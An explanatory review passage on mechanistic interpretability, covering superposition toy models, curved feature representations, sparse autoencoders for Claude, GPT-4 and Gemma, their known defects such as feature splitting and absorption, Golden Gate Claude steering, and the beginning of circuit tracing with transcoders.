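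B and E: r² cos 72° + b = 0

These two equations give r² = 1.447 and b = −0.447. C and D are 144° away from A, so their totals are 1.447 × (−0.809) − 0.447 = −1.618, which the ReLU sets to zero. The network recovers a single active feature exactly, even though it stores five features in two numbers.

Now suppose A and C are both active, each with a value of 1:

| Feature | Total before the ReLU | Output | Correct value |
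|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.447 × (1 − 0.809) − 0.447 = −0.171 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1.447 × (0.309 + 0.309) − 0.447 = 0.447 | 0.447 | 0 |
| C | 1.447 × (1 − 0.809) − 0.447 = −0.171 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1.447 × (0.309 − 0.809) − 0.447 = −1.171 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1.447 × (0.309 − 0.809) − 0.447 = −1.171 | 0 | 0 |

Both real features vanish, and B appears at 0.447 even though it is absent. Two neighbours do less damage to each other. If A and B are active, both outputs are 1.447 instead of 1, and no false feature appears.

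Even when only one feature is active, the network reproduces its value exactly only if that value is 1. It outputs 0.276 for a value of 0.5, and 0 for anything below about 0.31. Training balances errors over the whole range of values, so a trained network's weights will differ somewhat from these.

Whether the pentagon is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then about 20% of inputs contain exactly one active feature and only 2.3% contain more. If each is active half the time, 81% of inputs contain more than one, and the pentagon makes errors on nearly every input. Storing only two features, at right angles, would lose the other three but get those two right.

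### Phase changes and shapes

An even smaller network shows why the switch to superposition can be sudden. Suppose it must store two equally important features in one number, and each is active with probability p. It could store one feature and always output the average for the other, with an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it could store the features as opposites, +1 and −1. With no bias, it then makes errors only when both are active, and the expected squared error is p²/3.

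At p = 0.05, dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.016 and sharing gives 0.0008. At p = 1, dropping gives 0.083 and sharing gives 0.333. The losses are equal at p = 4/7, where the better choice switches from sharing to dropping. Elhage and colleagues calculated similar crossovers for features of unequal importance and trained ten networks at each setting to test the predictions. In both the theory and the experiments, a feature went abruptly from being absent to sharing a dimension or having one to itself, which they compared to a phase change in physics.

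They next gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To see how much space each feature got, they measured its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ scaled to a length of 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. The results clustered at a few fractions, each matching a regular shape.

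| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons on a sphere would arrange themselves as they repel each other. Interference between features acts somewhat like that repulsion. The 30-dimensional network combined many small shapes at right angles to one another, so each feature interfered only with the few others in its own shape.

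The shapes are less regular when features differ. In a network whose five features form a pentagon, making one feature rarer lets the others move closer to it. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs and the network stops representing the rare feature. Features that tend to occur together usually get directions at right angles, or side by side if there is no room. Features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions, which fits the way InceptionV1 mixes cars into dog neurons.

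Superposition can still leave some features unrepresented. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model and describes a partial regime, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions but still drops some. The features it does represent interfere with one another.

### From the toy model to real networks

The experiments showed that superposition can occur in a trained neural network, and that it helps only when features are sparse and there are more useful features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also trained a small network to compute absolute values in superposition, which showed that a network can use superposition for computation as well as storage.

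These results can't be used to work out how much superposition a real network has, because the researchers chose the number of features, their sparsity and their importance, and nobody knows those quantities for a language model. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and thought there was a good chance that the neat geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model.

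In the basic version of the model, h is more like the residual stream of a transformer than a layer of MLP neurons, because nothing acts separately on the individual numbers in h. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved, and that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. Her argument applies to networks near full capacity, since a network with room to spare doesn't need to compress anything.

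If superposition occurs, it complicates the study of weights as well as activations. In the pentagon, the table WᵀW connects A to B with a weight of 0.447, although the two features are unrelated. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such weights a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than why it gave a particular answer.

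### An attempt to design the problem away

Three months before the toy-model paper, many of the same researchers at Anthropic had tried to build language models with less superposition. They replaced the function that MLP neurons apply to their totals with a "softmax linear unit", or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest numbers. SoLU leaves a list with one large entry, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), almost unchanged, but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. A feature stored in a single neuron therefore keeps its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it.

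SoLU alone made neurons look much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers restored normal performance by following the SoLU with a LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a list of activations.

Elhage and colleagues compared 60 random neurons from a SoLU model with 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes. Some of the authors judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes reading about 20 pieces of text that activated it strongly, and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they marked about 35% of neurons interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. The difference was smaller at the largest size, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, where the shares were 33% and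 42%.

Some neurons were very specific. Three responded to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and another responded to numbers only when they counted people. With SoLU, the team understood many neurons in early layers, where it had made almost no progress before.

The added LayerNorm lets the network keep using features that are hard to see in SoLU's output. When a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU shrinks all their activations, but LayerNorm scales them back up. One researcher checked this on a neuron for "left" and "right" by sorting about a thousand examples. After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and unblinded, but the team thought the effect was too striking to be an accident.

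Elhage and colleagues saw the loss and recovery of performance as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition, because the hypothesis predicts it. But LayerNorm can also improve training for other reasons, which is why they had originally added it, so the result isn't conclusive. They also lost confidence in their measure of interpretability. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several others when it is weakly active, so an architecture that favours large activations may improve the score without making the neuron any easier to interpret overall.

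### From neurons to learned features

Superposition gave researchers a reason to stop treating neurons as the basic units. If there are more features than neurons, no set of axes can give each feature its own axis, so most neurons must respond to mixtures of features. Even careful study of individual neurons would keep producing explanations that combine unrelated things, such as "cats and cars".

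The theory also suggested how to find the features. In the pentagon, neither of the two numbers in h means much alone. But most inputs contain at most one active feature, so if you plot h for many inputs, nearly all the points fall on five lines leading out from the centre, one for each feature. A program could look for these lines without knowing in advance what they meant, by searching for a set of directions of which only a few are needed for any one input. This is the idea behind sparse autoencoders, which became the field's main tool from 2023.

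Besides superposition, Shone and Dunlap also attribute the change to the fact that representations seemed to vary from one layer to the next and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. By late 2026 some researchers thought the field had moved too quickly, and Cammarata argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The search for learned features relies on a second assumption, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. In its simplest form, each feature has one direction in activation space, and the network's state is the sum of the active features:

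state = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words, provided a famous early example. If you take the list for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", you get something close to the list for "queen". This suggests that there are directions for gender and royalty.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect features to be directions: a neuron in the next layer can then pick one out in a single step. Elhage and colleagues thought that networks could store information in other ways, but that this would generally be inefficient.

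In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the hypothesis into two claims. They rejected the claim that every feature is a single direction but kept the claim that the network's state is a sum of a few features.

### Circles for days and months

A feature with several dimensions is interesting only if it isn't just a combination of simpler ones. Engels and colleagues called a feature irreducible if it can't be split into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds. They grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and tested each group for irreducibility. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century arranged in circles. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

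The network trained on addition modulo 113 had also used circles, but that was the only task it had learned. Engels and colleagues tested whether language models would use their circles for ordinary calendar problems, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems. GPT-2 also had the circles but solved only 8 of the day problems and 10 of the month problems, so having a circle does not mean that a model can calculate with it.

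They then changed the position on the circle. In the example, they might move the point for "Monday" to where "Thursday" should be and replace everything else at that token with average values. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as effectively as replacing the token's whole list of activations. That is good evidence that the models use the circle for these problems. The researchers found few other such features that they could interpret, and didn't know whether their method had missed them or few exist.

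It is also unclear whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the representation towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more directly and concluded that the days are seven separate states arranged in a circle.

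They steered Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at a constant speed, starting in an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. When they gave it sentences with 22 different clock times, the representation moved mostly along a separate direction, almost at right angles to the plane of the circle. Within the plane, clock times moved it by at most 6.3°, about as far as phrases like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. When the model had to predict an hour, steering halfway to the next day had almost no effect, while steering along the separate direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

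This makes the weekday circle a weaker objection to single-direction features than it first seemed. Seven overlapping directions, one for each day, would produce much the same picture. The explanation still has to include the calendar order, which a plain list of seven features would leave out.

### Counting characters along a curve

A word's position in a line of text is a better example of a curved feature. Suppose a document wraps its lines at 40 characters, and a line begins with the 34 characters "Four score and seven years ago our". The next word, "fathers", would add eight more, including the space before it, so the model should start a new line. But a language model receives only tokens, so it has to work out how many characters each one contains and keep a running count.

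Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line to decide where to break it. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the 150 averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. When they replaced the average for the true count with that for another count, within those six dimensions, the model changed where it broke the line. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

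The rippling curve is a compromise between giving each count its own direction, which would take 150 dimensions, and using a straight line, which would take only one but make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the width of the line, which another curve represents. Certain attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when the count is a particular distance from the limit. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters are left.

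A linear probe alone would not have revealed most of this. It predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so a researcher could easily have concluded that the model represented the count as a single direction.

The same group had first found the mechanism using ordinary learned features. Ten of them covered the curve, each active over its own range of counts, with about two active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The features are easier to discover, but they break one simple quantity into many pieces and connections, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". The curve is simpler, but it took them much longer to find, and the method may not work for concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale.

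### Steering along curves, and breaking them into pieces

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that curved representations are common and that researchers need to follow the curves. Its simplest example is a network that predicts the next image of a car driving in a valley. The network represents the car's position along a curved string of points. Steering the network along this curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill, but steering it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images and sometimes made the car jump to a different place.

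Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* did something similar with the weekday circle in Llama-3.1 8B. Moving around the circle from Monday to Friday made the model's answer pass through the days in order, while moving straight across produced tokens that were not days. This is compatible with the results of Gupta and colleagues, who also found a smoother change when they intervened near the end of the network. They suggest that late layers mostly represent the upcoming output, and a probability can shift gradually from Monday to Tuesday even if the model represents no day in between.

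There is some evidence that models also calculate with curves. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) includes a study of a part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers using circular representations of them.

If many features are curves, a list of directions can fail to show what the model represents, even if every entry is accurate. Goodfire found a region of activation space where words were arranged by how well they rhymed with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder had divided this region into more than 20 features, and their labels, such as words beginning with "Hor" and terms related to statistical correlation, did not reveal the connection to rhyme.

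Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes an experiment with artificial data containing spheres, doughnuts and other shapes. Depending on the settings, a sparse autoencoder used either a separate feature for each point on a shape or a few shared features as coordinates for the whole shape. In real networks, Goodfire found something in between, where each feature covers a region and the regions overlap. For example, on a curve representing temperature, one feature was active for cold weather and another for extreme heat.

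Goodfire's researchers recovered whole shapes by grouping features by how they were active together. They also developed an alternative to sparse autoencoders that divides activations into small multi-dimensional spaces instead of single directions (bdtechtalks, *Inside BSF*).

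## Large-scale decomposition: extracting millions of features

Starting in 2023, researchers searched for learned features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to express a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. Researchers don't have to label data or guess in advance what the features will mean. Within nine months of the first results on small language models, Anthropic and OpenAI had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

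### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first run a language model on a large body of text and save its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after the middle layer. Each token gives one list of numbers, x. The autoencoder processes this list in two steps:

encoder: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

decoder: x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The encoder computes each feature's activation fᵢ the way a neuron computes its own, with weights eᵢ and bias cᵢ. It has the same form as the step that read five features out of two numbers in the pentagon. The decoder then approximates x by multiplying each fᵢ by that feature's direction dᵢ, a list as long as x, and adding the results to a constant list b.

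Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce the loss:

L = |x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the features' total activation. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and nothing would push each feature towards a single meaning. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

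The setting λ determines the weight given to sparsity. A high value gives short sums that lose more of x, and a low value gives accurate sums that are too long to read. A longer list of features has room for rarer and more specific ones, but takes more computing power and data to train.

Neither term measures whether people can understand the features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case with an infinite list of features, one for every possible activation. A single feature per token would then reconstruct each activation perfectly but reveal nothing about the network.

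The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate activations, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose x consists of a single feature with a true activation of 4, and λ is 1. An estimate of 4 gives a loss of 0 + 4 = 4, while an estimate of 3.5 gives 0.25 + 3.5 = 3.75, the lowest possible. In this simple case, the autoencoder underestimates each activation by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than that.

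### One activation as a sum of named features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, gave Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, the unfinished text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". They decomposed the activations halfway through the network. At the word "feels", the result has this form:

x ≈ b + 5.2 × (wanting to be alone) + 3.8 × (sadness) + other terms

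The labels are real, but the coefficients are only illustrative. The full sum has more terms, but fewer than 300 features, out of at least a million, were active on an average token.

The first feature became active at "alone" and stayed active. The second became active at "John feels", before the model had produced any word for an emotion. Templeton and colleagues switched off each active feature in turn, and these two had the largest effects on whether the model favoured "sad" over "happy". Some strongly active features were less informative, such as one for the word "alone" and another for "be" in phrases like "want to be". The sum of features therefore shows what the model represents at a token, but researchers have to switch features off to find out which ones affected the answer.

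### How a feature gets its label

An autoencoder gives each feature a number, not a name. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, labelled their features with a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons:

1. They recorded a feature's activation on every token of 50,000 short pieces of text.
2. They showed GPT-4 five of the pieces with the highest activations and asked it what the feature responds to.
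3. They gave GPT-3.5 this explanation and asked it to predict the activations on ten other pieces, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
4. They calculated the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, and used it as the feature's score.

The paper reports results for the first five features of one autoencoder. The features are in arbitrary order, so these five are a fairer sample than hand-picked examples.

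| GPT-4's label | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The second label is useless for predicting the feature, and the fifth is not much better. A low score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning or that GPT-4 failed to find it.

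High scores can be misleading too. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score, although the feature is inactive for most uses of the word. The score depends mainly on whether a label covers the cases where the feature is active, and less on whether it also covers cases where the feature is inactive. This problem gets worse as lists of features grow longer and the features become more specific.

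### First results on small models

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues published a study of the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of 150 learned features with those of 150 directions from each of several other methods, including principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The learned features scored far higher in the early layers, but the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. They thought the labelling might partly explain this, because features in late layers often make more sense in terms of the output they lead to, which GPT-4 did not see.

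They also tested whether the model used the features when doing the indirect-object task from the study of GPT-2 small. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced some of the feature values with those from a second sentence that had a different name. They needed to change fewer learned features than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the second sentence.

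The reconstructions left out a lot of information that was useful to the model. When the researchers replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's version, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so the model had become much less certain of the next token.

### 4,096 features from 512 neurons

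A month later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) decomposed the MLP block of a one-layer transformer. One of the block's 512 neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The group at Anthropic had by then given up on designing models with readable neurons, which it had tried with softmax linear units. A small example shows why. A neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron detects one situation, the model gets that one right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on in two of the situations, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings even without superposition, so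 a polysemantic neuron doesn't by itself prove superposition.

Bricken and colleagues instead left the model as it was and trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations. Their main run learned 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

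The researchers had picked this feature partly because a program can easily recognise Arabic script. To find out about typical features, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated the interpretability of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning he could not guess what they represented. The median for features was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

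One rater from the team is weak evidence for a general claim, but automated tests gave the same ranking. In one test, Claude used the label of a feature or neuron to judge which tokens that feature or neuron made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the MLP block's contribution the features captured. They compared the model's loss when it used the reconstruction with its loss when they removed the block's output. By this measure, the features recovered 79% of the contribution, and a run with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

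### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer transformer is a very weak language model, so results on one did not show whether the method would work on a commercial model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported results from three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

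Many features were dead, meaning they did not activate on any of 10 million tokens. The share rose from about 2% in the smallest autoencoder to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had only about 12 million working features. Amodei's figure of more than 30 million for this model matches its total number of features, including the dead ones.

Some features were more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. One responded to errors in computer code, including division by zero and invalid inputs. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers increased the feature's activation on correct code, the model predicted an error message. Setting the activation below zero on code with a bug made the model predict the output the code would have given without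 the bug.

Templeton and colleagues checked whether the autoencoder had merely rediscovered neurons. In a random sample of features, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. In an automated comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the features were significantly easier to interpret on average.

These results showed that a production model contains a very large number of interpretable directions, and that at least some of them affect its output as their labels suggest. The features found included some for deception, secrecy and biological weapons. The researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from these, since a model can represent lying because it is processing a story about a liar.

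### Golden Gate Claude

One feature in the largest autoencoder responded to the Golden Gate Bridge's name and to descriptions of the bridge in several languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It responded more weakly to some other San Francisco landmarks and to some similar bridges elsewhere.

Templeton and colleagues held this feature at ten times its maximum normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had chosen the feature's label by looking at what activates it, then steered the model in conversations where the feature would normally be inactive, so the result was a fair test of the label. It reveals less about the feature's ordinary role because the value was so extreme.

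On May 23, 2024, two days after the paper came out, Anthropic put the steered model online for 24 hours under the name Golden Gate Claude. It mentioned the bridge in conversations on almost any subject. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic had caused this behavior by changing the strength of one internal feature, without instructing or retraining the model.

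The demonstration gave many people outside the field their first look at interpretability, and they could see that it worked without knowing any mathematics. The paper had already attracted attention among programmers. In a blog post named after the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the software developer Simon Willison wrote of "big advances" and highlighted the features for sycophantic and sarcastic praise.

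### GPT-4 and the unexplained remainder

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss then consists only of the reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the activations.

To check this, they took trained autoencoders, kept the same features active, and looked for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. With the older method, these were higher on average than the activations the autoencoder had produced, while TopK showed no such bias. TopK also reconstructed more accurately with the same number of active features. Its drawback is that every token gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated the text is.

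Gao and colleagues also reduced the share of dead features, which had been as high as 90% in some of their tests. They initialized the encoder weights to match the decoder's directions and added a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the other features missed. In the GPT-4 autoencoder, only 7% of features were dead.

The autoencoder still left much unexplained. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the measure that other researchers commonly used, but that measure compares the reconstruction with erasing the whole residual stream at that layer, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

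As models grow, each small improvement in loss takes far more computing power than the one before, so a modest rise in loss can cancel the benefit of most of that computing power. The 10% figure therefore does not mean that the autoencoder missed 90% of the features. But the last improvements in loss distinguish a leading model from a weaker one, so an explanation that leaves them out could miss the abilities that people most want to understand.

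Some features were also hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that many randomly sampled activations, especially from GPT-4, did not fit a single meaning.

### Gemma Scope

Anthropic and OpenAI did not release their models' weights, and few researchers elsewhere could afford to train large autoencoders. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Gemma Scope* by publishing more than 400 autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The autoencoders cover every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

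The collection has more than 30 million features, although many probably overlap. Training it took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk.

These autoencoders use JumpReLU, another replacement for the original penalty. Training adjusts a separate threshold for each feature. Activations above the threshold stay the same, and those below it become zero. The penalty depends on how many features are active, not on the size of their activations, so it does not shrink them. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU can use more features for some tokens than for others.

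### Splitting and missing concepts

The features that an autoencoder finds depend on how many it has room for. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their autoencoder had one feature for base64 text when it had 512 features in total, and three when it had 4,096. One of the three responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the text that activated it and found ordinary readable characters.

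A single feature in a small autoencoder often corresponds to several more specific features in a larger one. "Towards Monosemanticity" called this feature splitting. In one example, a feature for base64 text split into several, including one for letters and one for digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token. Two digits in a row usually form a single token, so after a token with one digit, the next token is unlikely to start with another. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest autoencoder corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

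Feature splitting is harmless if the shorter list of features summarizes the longer one, as Bricken and colleagues suggested. But it leaves no obvious answer to how many features a model has, and a statement such as "the model has a feature for San Francisco" is true only for a particular autoencoder.

Even the largest sets of extracted features were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they found that a concept usually had its own feature only if it was common enough in the text. The cut-off was slightly below one occurrence per N tokens, where N is the number of working features. To capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an autoencoder would need about a billion working features, roughly 80 times as many as the largest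 one had.

A combination of features can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Still, Templeton and colleagues thought their lists of features were probably too short by orders of magnitude. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet had.

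### Absorption and nested lists

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied a less obvious defect in *A is for Absorption* (2024). A feature can seem to detect a general concept reliably but not activate on particular examples, because more specific features have absorbed them.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents an elephant as the sum of two directions at right angles, one for "animal" and one for "elephant", each with an activation of 1. An autoencoder that learns these two features incurs a penalty of 2λ whenever the text mentions an elephant. If its "elephant" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The "animal" feature then stays off for elephants but still activates for other animals.

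A researcher who looked at the texts that activate the "animal" feature would see only animals and find nothing wrong. They would discover the mistake only by searching for texts about animals that don't activate the feature. Anyone who used such a feature to watch for dangerous behaviour would likewise not notice the cases it misses. TopK and JumpReLU do not remove the problem, since they too favour one active feature over two.

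One remedy is to use nested autoencoders, also called Matryoshka autoencoders after the Russian dolls. Training requires the first part of the feature list, perhaps the first thousand features, to reconstruct the activations on its own. Successively longer parts must do the same, up to the full list. The shortest part has no room for a separate elephant feature, so its "animal" feature has to be active for elephants too. More specific features can then come later in the list without replacing the general ones. Researchers were still proposing other remedies in 2026, such as the one in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026).

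*Gemma Scope 2*, which Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, uses nested training. In *Gemma Scope*, the company credits this method with finding more useful concepts and fixing flaws. The release covers every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company said the work took about 110 petabytes of storage and involved training more than a trillion parameters, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

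*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also adds a penalty on features that are active on too many tokens. Some of its autoencoders had a final round of training in which the loss included how much the language model's predictions change when the reconstructed activations replace the originals. This trains the autoencoders to preserve the parts of the activations that affect the output, which they can lose even when the reconstruction error is small.

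### Whether the features are the model's own units

A feature that people can interpret may not be a unit the network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, distinguishes recoverability from interpretability and usefulness. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

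They did find some evidence that the features are more than a product of the method. They trained a second one-layer transformer from a different random starting point, then trained a separate autoencoder on it. For each feature in the first model, they found the most similar one in the second. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But both models had learned from the same text, so similar features could partly reflect patterns in that text.

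The effects of steering and ablation are better evidence, because the original training method uses only the activations at one place, not what the network does with them afterwards. If raising a feature changes the output as expected from its label, the network must be sensitive to that direction. But the direction need not be a basic unit. In the elephant example, the feature that had absorbed "animal" would also steer a model towards elephants, although it combines two of the model's features.

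Other results suggest that there may be no single correct list of features. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity changed smoothly, and no setting stood out as the natural choice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that even repeated training on the same data gives different features. The ten features that covered Claude 3.5 Haiku's curved representation of line length divide up something that has a simpler description. The interpretability scores are also in doubt, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such scores can be just as good for untrained networks.

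A feature may also be spread over several layers. Templeton and colleagues suspected that this is common in large models, because training does little to confine a feature to one layer. An autoencoder on the residual stream can capture what earlier layers have contributed to a feature, but not what later layers will add. It also shows only which features are active at one point in the network, not the steps that lead from one feature to the next. For this reason Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which imitate the computation of an MLP block and make those steps easier to follow.

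## Causal tracing: following a model's steps on real prompts

If a sparse autoencoder finds an active feature for Texas at the word "Dallas", researchers still have to find out whether the model uses that feature as a step towards naming the state's capital. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for following such steps on a single prompt. In case studies published the same day in March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

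### From autoencoders to transcoders

Sparse autoencoders are awkward for this purpose because neurons lie between one layer's features and the next layer's. A neuron applies its function to the total of many inputs, so the effect of one input depends on the others. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the total of a neuron that replaces negative totals with zero. The feature raises the neuron's activation from 1 to 3 if the other inputs add up to 1, but leaves it at 0 if they add up to −3. A layer has thousands of neurons, so it is hard to say how much one feature contributed to another.

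A transcoder avoids this by predicting the MLP block's output from its input with a small number of features, so researchers can follow the features and leave the neurons out. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can add to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one:

fᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ · x)

MLP output at layer l ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(l), for all features i in layers 1 to l

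Here x is the residual stream at the feature's layer, eᵢ holds the feature's input weights, and dᵢ(l) is the list of numbers the feature contributes at layer l. As with an autoencoder, training reduces the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty together. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

Letting features span several layers makes explanations shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. But if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" over several layers, the shorter explanation hides this.

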